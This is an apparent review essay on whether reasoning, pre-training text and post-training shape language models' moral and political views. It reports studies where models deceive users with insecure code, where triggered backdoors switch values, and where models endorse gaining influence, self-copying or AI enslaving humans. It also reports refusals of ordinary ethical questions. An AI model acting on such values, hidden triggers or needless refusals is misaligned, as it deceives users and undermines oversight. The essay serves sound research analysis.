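*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The models' positions changed systematically when they reasoned in writing before picking an option. Thinking mode moved Qwen's economic scores to the left, but it did not make models more moderate across the board. The leftward move could partly be attenuation towards the centre, because the paper's main method places a model there if it answers at random.

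### Does longer reasoning remove mistakes?

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, but some patterns of answers are mistakes on almost any view, such as judging the same act differently because of a person's race. The study of 100 scenarios included ten cases in three versions each, with a different kind of person in each version. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the version in three of the ten cases with thinking off and in one with thinking on. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the number fell from two cases to one. For Claude and Gemini, it was one in both settings.

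This is encouraging, but it covers only four cases, and some of the versions differed in ways that might matter morally, such as a criminal record. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning weakened stereotyped associations in some model families but not in others.

A preference for whichever option comes first is a clearer mistake, and reasoning can make it worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures risk. They estimated how much each model values a portfolio (V) and how this affects its choice:

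V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

log(P(A) / P(B)) = α + κ(V(A) − V(B))

Here β is the model's aversion to risk, κ is how strongly the portfolios' value drives its choice, and α is its bias towards the first position. When the two portfolios are equally good, only α affects the choice, and the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 50% without bias. The table applies this formula to the estimates of α for four small models, which answered either directly or after an instruction to explain their reasoning first.

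| Model | Chance of choosing A, direct | Chance of choosing A, with reasoning | Risk aversion β, direct | Risk aversion β, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Three models favoured the first option much more after reasoning, and Qwen switched to favouring the second. Reasoning also made the models more decisive in general, but this does not explain these shifts. For Llama, κ rose nearly fivefold while α rose about fifteenfold, so position gained influence relative to the portfolios. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the position bias.

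The four models' attitudes to risk moved somewhat closer together. The gap between the most and least risk-averse models shrank from 0.0083 to 0.0059. But rewording the question with reasoning off moved Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043, so a change of this size is weak evidence of convergence.

These results are evidence against the assumption that longer reasoning is always better reasoning. They are weaker evidence about leading models, which developers have trained to reason at length, than about small models prompted to explain themselves.

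### Does the reasoning settle the answer?

In the study of 100 scenarios, the models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict. The two most common were utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, and deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions. Turning on extended reasoning changed the named theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, and for every model it changed the theory more often than the verdict. Claude named a different theory in nine scenarios but changed its verdict in one.

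We would expect that if models often reach a verdict first and then find a justification. But some of the changes are noise, because the named theory also varied between repeated runs in the same mode, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. The models also didn't shift in a common direction. DeepSeek named utilitarianism in 48% of its answers with thinking on, up from 43% with it off. GPT-5.5 named both theories slightly more often, and the other three models hardly changed.

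Reasoning has a clearer effect when a model is under pressure to act against its own moral judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models whose choices departed from their judgement under such pressure. In both, an instruction to think about what was at stake moved the choice back towards the model's judgement, and did so more than a task of the same length in which the model only restated the situation. In one of them, OLMo-3, simply naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

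So reasoning can determine what a model does. But it moved each model's conduct towards that model's own judgement, which makes the model more coherent without making different models converge. If two models judged an act differently, the same instruction would make their conduct differ more.

### Reasoning from different starting points

The claim that reasoners with different values reach the same conclusions is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, but doing so usually causes some other harm or loss. The models answered each variant once with no ethical guidance and once under each of nine outlooks, such as utilitarianism, fairness or family loyalty.

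Reasoning made Qwen and Gemini pull the lever more often, by 7 percentage points each (from 59% to 66% for Qwen). Ding and colleagues describe this as more utilitarian. But each model went through the 27 cases only once, so 7 points is about two answers. Pulling the lever also isn't always the utilitarian choice. In one case it saves the model's best friend by killing a stranger.

The effect of reasoning varied across models. Ding and colleagues report that it reduced Claude Sonnet's agreement with the public, but their figures rise from 56% to 59%, so the direction is unclear. Some of their other comparisons, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, are between different models rather than two modes of the same model.

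The ethical outlook in the prompt affected the models' choices far more than reasoning did. The models pulled the lever in 66% of cases with no guidance, 82% under utilitarianism and 31% under family loyalty. When the choice was between a best friend and five strangers, they saved the friend 81% of the time under family loyalty and 13% under fairness. This shows that the models can argue from many principles on request, but not that they hold those principles.

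The arguments a model reads can also affect its answers. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models about 107 contested issues, first with no arguments and then with arguments that people had written for one or both sides. On many issues, the models changed their answers to suit the arguments supplied. There were exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, moved 12.2 percentage points towards supporting a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against it. A model in thinking mode has to supply its own arguments, and which ones it produces depends on its training. Two models could therefore both weigh arguments well and still disagree because they considered different ones.

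In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to use reasoning to reproduce particular people's views. They trained a separate copy of a model on the survey answers of each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American voters. Each copy wrote a short argument and then an answer, and was rewarded when the answer matched the one in the survey.

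The training method, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts match the survey answer and earn 1, and the others earn 0. Leaving aside the separate rewards for format and length, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two matching attempts get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the matching attempts more likely, including their arguments. No part of the reward depends on whether the argument is good, so the process looks a lot like motivated reasoning in people.

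In one example from a right-wing American voter, the question was whether it is "not really that big a problem" if some people have better chances in life than others. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B disagreed and said that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training, it agreed, though it still appealed to opportunity. It argued that some inequality is needed to reward hard work, as long as everyone has basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves.

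The researchers gave the copies new questions and scored their answers by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly given answers and has a maximum of 100. Training on example arguments followed by GRPO beat training on the examples alone in eight of nine comparisons. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GRPO also gave the model more practice on the same person's answers. Even the best copies were rough likenesses. They scored 71 for the Swiss candidates, against 50 for random answers, and 53 for the German parties and 45 for the American voters, against 33 for random answers.

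The models also imitated left-wing Swiss candidates better than centrist or right-wing ones. To find out why, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer and trained Llama again. Right-wing profiles became easier to learn and left-wing ones harder, as one would expect if the model itself leans left. But the reversed right-wing profiles still scored below the original left-wing ones, so the researchers suggest that left-wing views may be intrinsically easier to model. That would not make those views better supported, because a view can be easy to predict when its holders' answers follow a regular pattern.

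If reasoning can support many different starting values like this, models that reason better should give answers that fit their own values more closely. As they improved, models with similar values would then agree more, while those with different values might disagree more sharply. In the kidney case, a model that gives the most weight to equal treatment would answer more confidently that the choice should be random, and one that emphasizes desert would answer more confidently that Patient A should get the kidney.

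A defender of the argument could fairly object that these copies never had the chance to follow the better argument, because the reward fixed their answers in advance. A better test would train models to hold opposed views with reasoning turned off, then turn it on and stop rewarding particular answers. If the models' views moved closer together over long reasoning, that would be evidence that reasoning overcomes different starting points. If each model instead found better arguments for the views it had been given, that would count against the defender's argument.

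### Agreement that training could explain

Even where reasoning models do agree, training may be the reason. *CORDA* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested avoided directly harming someone, even when avoiding it led to more harm overall, and needed explicit instructions to do otherwise. It connects this with safety training, in which a rule such as "avoid direct personal harm" is easier to satisfy than minimising total harm, which requires the model to compare the results of different actions. On this account, the models share a default because it is simple and their developers rewarded it.

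Differences in training can also look like an effect of reasoning. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had earlier found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether better reasoning would bring a "utilitarian turn". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and many wordings. On the standard trolley problem, GPT-4o had looked less utilitarian because it often refused to answer a user who asked "Should I...?" When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, all four models, reasoning or not, gave utilitarian answers.

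Part of the finding held up. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing someone off a bridge, reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian, though they often refused or gave other answers. But the comparison is between different models, so the difference may come from how OpenAI trained them.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that training does not fully explain the models' preference for allocating the kidney at random. The models rated it unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people), so they were not merely avoiding the choice. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged that Patient B was responsible before setting this aside in favour of equal treatment. The researchers also note that the gap between judgement and allocation grew with thinking. This shows that the preference is more than a reflex,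 but post-training could have taught the models the principle of equal treatment. Longer reasoning would then lead them to apply it more thoroughly, which would also widen the gap.

A small informal experiment tried to avoid trained answers by using an invented case that no model had seen. Five models were asked whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour, and were told that there would be no legal consequences. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the plan out of concern for the aliens' interests in 10 of 20 trials, and Qwen 3 32B did so in 16. The most capable model, GPT-OSS 120B, refused to answer in every trial.

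The rise fits the idea that better reasoners converge, but it is very weak evidence. A gap as large as the one between 10 and 16 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and one person classified all the answers. The experiment also compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Although the aliens were new, the question was about slavery, and every model had been trained on a great deal of text about why slavery is wrong. The experimenter proposes repeating the test on a base model, which would rule out post-training as the cause but not the training text.

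## Training data and fine-tuning as sources of political views

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show where its political lean comes from. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with three models and concluded that models' left lean comes more from post-training than from pre-training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the text in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found that it already leaned left. Both conclusions may well be right, but showing this takes care because the studies tested different models in different ways.

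### Base models and the assistants made from them

Aldahoul and colleagues gave their American voter questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each. They placed each version on a scale fitted to human respondents, which runs from −5 (strongly Democratic) to 5 (strongly Republican).

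| Model | Move to the left, 2022 questions | Move to the left, 2024 questions | Conservative answers in 2022, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 46% → 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 37% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | 26% → 17% |

On the 2022 questions, all three tuned versions scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. The shifts from tuning imply that the base models scored about 0.65 for Qwen, 0.15 for Falcon and −1.73 for Llama. Tuning therefore made the models converge, reducing a spread of about 2.4 points to almost nothing. On the 2024 questions, the tuned versions were more spread out, from −1.84 to −2.66, and the average strong Democrat scored −2.53.

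Capability does not explain this well. Llama 3.1 70B has ten times as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 7B, yet the two tuned models took nearly the same position on the 2022 questions, and Qwen's was far from that of its own base model. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) notes that Faulborn and colleagues also found that base models were relatively neutral and tuned ones leaned left.

Fine-tuning also makes models more likely to give neutral answers, an effect that tests offering only "Support" and "Oppose" can't detect. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and allowed neutral answers. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version to 22.1% in the tuned version for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

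### What the training text contains

The idea that models take their politics from the web is older than either study. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used questions from Pew Research Center surveys to compare models' answers with those of American demographic groups. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, cite that paper as evidence that models echo the people over-represented in web text, an assumption they then challenge. But a model's resemblance to a group is indirect evidence of what its training data contained.

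Ceron and colleagues measured the political leaning of training text directly. They chose three models whose pre-training text does not overlap (OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B) and sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each model's pre-training text. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. OLMo's developers have also published its post-training data, so the researchers could follow that model through every stage they studied.

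| Training text | Model | Political documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pre-training | OLMo 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, late pre-training | OLMo 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, pre-training | Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, pre-training | Pythia | 6.2% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers, post-training | OLMo 3 | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
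| Preference pairs, post-training | OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The post-training sets contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The classifier may understate the imbalance, because on a test set of news articles it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count of news sites, based on each outlet's known leaning, also found more left-leaning sources in the three pre-training collections where such a count was possible.

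For the last column, the researchers scored stances on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. A text collection's stance on an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and instructions and sampling repeatedly. The average correlation was 0.88 over seven comparisons (the preference pairs count twice because the researchers compared them with two versions of OLMo). Pythia's 0.66 is not statistically significant, since the model gave many invalid answers.

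A correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems that models learned their views from a particular text collection. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Any left-leaning collection or model will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, so the two will correlate strongly even if the model learned nothing from that collection. The correlation would have to hold within each group of four to show that models follow their text issue by issue, and four issues provide very little data.

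The collections are also much alike. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, although they share few documents. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own text, and that text correlates at 0.96 with someone else's, then the model's correlation with the other text can't be lower than:

0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71

So Falcon 2 would look like a fairly close match for text it had never seen. This makes it hard to trace a model's views to its own training text, but it strengthens the shared-data explanation of convergence, because models may converge even if their training texts don't overlap, as long as developers collect those texts from the same web.

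### Faint views or erratic answers?

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a view is. If a text collection scores 0.5 on the four left-wing issues and −0.5 on the right-wing ones, a model that scores 0.05 and −0.05 correlates with it perfectly, even though the model's answers would read as neutral. A base model could therefore match its training text closely, as Ceron and colleagues found, and still be near the political centre, as Aldahoul and colleagues found.

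The base models tested by Ceron and colleagues had weak stances, which were not significantly different from zero on two of the eight issues for OLMo and Falcon and on four for Pythia. Tuning changed the strength of OLMo's stances but not their direction. The example answers used for tuning expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training text on five issues, which fits the idea that tuning amplifies an existing leaning.

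But base models may look neutral simply because they answer erratically. We can check this roughly with the conservative answers in the first table. Suppose Qwen's base model held the same views as the tuned version, but answered a share q of the questions by coin flip. Its share of conservative answers would be:

(1 − q) × 20% + q × 50%

This equals the observed 46% when q is about 0.87. Two coin flips agree only half the time, so reversing the order of the options should have left agreement at 1 − q/2, or about 57%. But all three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. For Llama, the same calculation gives a q of 0.27 and an expected agreement of 86%, which is consistent with that result. Coin flips could therefore explain why Llama's base model looks more moderate than the tuned one, but they can't explain the results for Qwen or Falcon.

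The researchers dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. Their check for order effects would not have caught a model that always preferred the word "Support", since its answers wouldn't depend on the order. Such a model would also have looked moderate, because some of the questions propose liberal policies and others conservative ones. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this, much as Faulborn and colleagues did, by including negated and reversed versions of each statement. Perhaps that is why they could detect a faint leaning.

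Measures that don't rely on questionnaires also suggest that base models lean left. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that base models scored near the centre on three political tests but leaned mildly left when they wrote freely. Their text used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress (such as "gun violence") slightly more than phrases typical of Republicans (such as "balanced budget"), their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and they were somewhat more positive about left-wing public figures. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers add noise to the tests. The free-text measures may also be unreliable, because Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English, and another language model judged the recommendations and the tone towards public figures.

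Researchers can also get steadier answers from a base model by first showing it a few answered questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers without these examples. With the examples, tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the models' leaning on several. For instance, both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B changed sides on stay-at-home parenting. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the view that tuning only amplifies a base model's existing leanings.

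Base models probably have a weak and patchy left lean, which tuning strengthens on many issues and overrides on some. The evidence comes from only three model families in each study, and no model appears in both. Ceron and colleagues also did not change any training data to test whether the model's views would follow. Giving the American voter questions to OLMo 3 at each stage of its training would be an easy way to connect the two lines of evidence.

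### How a small imbalance grows

Experiments on post-training do show cause and effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions and kept the 200 on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two parties' answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic in steps of 10, and did the same for groups divided by education and religion. They scored a model by:

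agreement = matches with Democrats / (matches with Democrats + matches with Republicans)

For example, a model that gives the Democratic answer to 120 questions, the Republican answer to 60 and some other answer to 20 scores 120/180, or 0.67. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, that score exaggerates the imbalance in the training data. Every model showed this exaggeration on reworded versions of the training questions, whichever group was in the majority. On questions the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

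The effect Liu and colleagues found could help explain how a modest imbalance in text becomes a strong lean in an assistant. The ratios Ceron and colleagues found imply that 62% to 72% of the political documents in pre-training text lean left, as do 82% to 86% of those in the post-training sets. However, Liu and colleagues trained only on opinion questions, whereas political documents make up under 3% of OLMo's post-training data, and nobody has shown that such a small share has the same effect.

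When the models in this experiment reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared and their answers roughly matched the mix in their training data. A model trained on more Republican answers still gave more of them, so reasoning did not make the models converge on a common view.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, to track how the views of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models changed as they were trained on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the change happened early in the training on example answers. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set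 of machine-written tasks, became no more neutral and supported immigration more often.

The later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the models' stances much less, although one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues explain that both answers in ordinary preference data usually take the same political position, so the model learns little about which position to take. When they built pairs whose answers differed in values, the models' stances did move. This makes it doubtful that the left lean comes mainly from raters rewarding liberal answers, and the people or models who write the examples may matter more.

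Training on other models' answers may also make models converge, independently of any reasoning. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and models trained on them learned to do the same. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained on a larger model's answers acquired the larger model's political preferences, even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. If many developers train on the output of a few popular assistants, their models will come to share those assistants' views.

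Pre-training still affects models after fine-tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma valued different things, and such differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of data from the same source. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers swapped the tuning data of two models and found that each mostly kept its own pattern of cognitive biases. Cognitive biases are errors of judgement, so this result may not apply to political views.

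### Where tuning drives models apart

If all post-training pulled models towards one outlook, their views on foreign affairs should converge too. Bladon and Bent tested this with seven pairs of base and tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which had acted less justifiably, and based their main results on 31 scenarios where the models usually named the other country in response, as they should if they really favour one side.

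Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After tuning, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose log-odds of favouring China rose from −0.15 to 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

Qwen 2.5 7B is also one of the models in the first table that moved to the American left. So tuning moved it closer to Western models on health care and gun control but further from them on China. We would expect this if developers share some aims but not others. It is difficult to explain if tuned models are simply reasoning their way to better-supported views.

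The pattern across developers is weaker than the Qwen result. Six of the seven moves were in the expected direction, but a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have preferences that a forced choice does not bring out, and the same doubt applies to the American voter questions.

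### Scale with the training text held fixed

None of these comparisons isolates size. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any other study. The researchers trained 255 base models with the same architecture, 85 on each of three fixed text collections, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. One collection contains openly licensed text, another filtered web pages, and the third a mix of web pages and machine-written rewordings. Within a collection, the source of the text stays the same, but the larger and smaller runs differ in the amount of computation and in how it was divided between model size and amount of text.

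The usual scaling law says that a model's error E falls with computation F as E = αF^−β. Held and colleagues compared the errors on two kinds of text, whose ratio is:

E₁ / E₂ = γF^Δβ

If Δβ is zero, the performance gap between two kinds of text stays the same as models grow. If it is negative, performance on the first kind catches up. Larger models narrowed the gap between written Canadian and American English in all three collections, while English from Nigeria and Sri Lanka fell further behind. Across ten varieties, performance improved faster on those with more speakers online (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). So scale can favour whatever is common in the training text. If the same holds for political opinions, larger models would learn the web's majority views disproportionately well. However, the study did not test political opinions, and predicting a dialect is different from endorsing a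 policy.

Held and colleagues tested models on statements about AI risk. They grouped 154 sets of questions into five clusters and measured the probability that each model gave to the risky answer. The questions come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions and compared models of different sizes. Anthropic's models were private, so outsiders could not check how much of a trend came from size.

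In all three collections, larger models more often endorsed improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves, but were no more inclined towards scheming (pursuing hidden aims) or incorrigibility (resisting correction). For every tenfold increase in computation, the probability of an incorrigible answer fell by 0.03, 0.29 or 0.39 percentage points, depending on the collection, and the probability of a scheming answer changed by between −0.06 and 0.02 points.

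These results show that answers to value-laden questions can move with scale when the source of the text is fixed and there is no post-training. This is a directional shift of a sort, and newer data or better tuning can't explain it. But the effects on scheming and incorrigibility are tiny, totaling less than one percentage point over the hundredfold range. The models are also small, since by the usual rule of thumb 10^20 operations can train only about a billion parameters. A base model that agrees with a statement about gaining influence may just be better at predicting what people write about AI, and some of the rise could be attenuation if the smallest models answered near chance.

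Held and colleagues also did not compare the models' value profiles with each other, so their study does not show whether the models converge. They have released all 255 models, so other researchers could give them a political questionnaire. If models trained on different collections grew more alike with scale, post-training could not be the reason.

### Is a left lean the price of harmlessness?

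Developers often say they aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless in post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". If so, capable assistants would converge because their developers share these aims, and their agreement would be little evidence that intelligence itself leads to these views.

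The argument relies heavily on moral foundations theory. Developers train for care and fairness, the foundations that liberals stress, while their guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity. But people on both sides of most political disputes appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion believe they are preventing a killing, and people who want more police are thinking of the victims of crime. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle such a dispute until somebody decides whose harm counts and how much.

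If Hagendorff is right that training models to be harmless necessarily moves them to the left, the effect should be clear on gun control, since guns so obviously cause harm. Yet Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on gun control, as they did on immigration and taxes. Models were mostly to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. Hagendorff could reply that developers pursue harmlessness imperfectly, but then the political result depends on how they pursue it, so a shift to the left is not inevitable.

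Tuning doesn't seem to produce a general concern for fairness. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes research in which tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants but put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. In other work it cites, models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race openly but much more when it was written in African American English, especially after training on human feedback. Models may have learned what to say when a question is plainly about race, which would affect their answers to a political questionnaire much more than their conduct.

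Hagendorff argues that an honest model has to accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. The argument is persuasive for factual questions, and Hagendorff cites a study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful about facts moved them to the left. But most items on political tests are about what a government should do. A model can accept everything climate scientists say and still have no view on how high a carbon tax should be. Expert opinion also doesn't always favour the left, since most economists are sceptical of rent control.

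Another premise is that left-led governments tend to have less inequality, better public health and fewer military conflicts, so anyone who wants to reduce harm should prefer their policies. The evidence is mostly correlational and much of it is American, and someone who cared more about economic growth or personal liberty would compare governments on different outcomes. It is also unclear how these outcomes would influence a model's views, since a person writing an example answer for training, such as a polite reply to an insult, isn't consulting research on life expectancy under different governments.

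Hagendorff also says that post-training appears to introduce models' political lean, and that they don't simply absorb it from web text. The shifts found by Aldahoul and colleagues support this, but the skewed pre-training text and the faint lean in base models are evidence that post-training isn't the only source. If some of the lean comes from web text, a model could lean left for reasons unrelated to harmlessness.

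Hagendorff considers neutrality neither feasible nor desirable, because real neutrality would mean indifference to harm. That argument seems hasty, since a model can refuse to help with a violent attack and still decline to say how it would vote. The rise in neutral answers after tuning also suggests that developers already push models toward neutrality. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of training on evenly mixed example answers brought models with a strong party preference back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. This shows that a political lean can be removed, but not that a model can be both balanced and harmless, because the models tested were not full assistants.

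A weaker claim is still defensible: developers who train models to be harmless and honest with current methods and data tend to get left-leaning models. Rozado notes that fine-tuning can also move a model to the right. Hagendorff would presumably expect such a model to be less honest or more harmful. Researchers could test this by tuning copies of one base model towards different political positions, training every copy on the same examples of refusing dangerous requests and correcting falsehoods, and then comparing how often each copy misleads people or helps them do harm.

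## Capable models given different views by their developers

Researchers have carried out part of that experiment by tuning copies of one model towards opposed political positions, but they did not check how honest or harmless each copy remained. Some companies have also released chatbots that they promote as having different values from the rest, such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. If greater capability led models to one set of views, these attempts should fail or produce less capable models.

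### Fine-tuning towards the left and right

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado made a left-wing version of GPT-3.5 by training it on magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker and on books by left-leaning writers, and a right-wing version by training it on National Review, The American Conservative and right-leaning books. Each version needed only about 7 million tokens of text, while developers pre-trained models of that generation on hundreds of billions. On political tests, each version scored on the side Rozado intended.

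*PoliTune* (Agiza and colleagues, 2024) also used social media posts to move small open models in both directions. The citizen-assembly retraining and the activation steering of Llama 3.1 8B moved models in both directions as well. These results don't show that such changes leave a model's ability intact, because political tests don't measure ability. The models were also old or small, so a defender of convergence could argue that more capable models would be harder to shift.

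### Broad changes from narrow training

A more capable model was easy to change by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. The harmful answers included praise for Nazi leaders and claims that AI should enslave humans.

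Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Its answers to other questions were harmful when the trigger was present and almost always normal when it wasn't, so the same parameters held two very different sets of values.

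*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were harmful, but about 99% still made sense, so the training had not simply broken the models. However, giving answers that make sense is much easier than scoring well on a hard benchmark. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the change.

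These experiments count against the idea that a capable model will keep decent values because it can understand the reasons for them. They also suggest that a model's views tend to change together. A plausible explanation is that the model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate one of them. A developer who rewards one trait may then also get others that usually accompany it. This would make some combinations of views harder to train than others because of patterns in human writing, regardless of which views are correct.

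However, the tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. With a fifth of its answers harmful, it behaves less consistently than the products that companies deliberately build and sell.

### The Washington Post's test

For The Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put political questions to six models and told each to answer in no more than 30 words. The questions came from a study at Dartmouth and Stanford. Schaul read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The percentages in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* correspond to these numbers of answers out of 30:

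| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| Arya (Gab) | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Arya's result is the most surprising. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model "with Christian values and conservative principles", but only one of Arya's answers was wholly right-leaning. Grok's lean to the left is far weaker evidence, because Grok gave twelve left-leaning answers and ten right-leaning ones.

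*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and argued that the Post's instructions had produced much of the result. The Post had set a word limit, asked for ninth-grade language and called the answer an essay, a form that usually argues for one side. With the same instructions, the figures were similar to the Post's. GPT-5.5's share of wholly left-leaning answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions.

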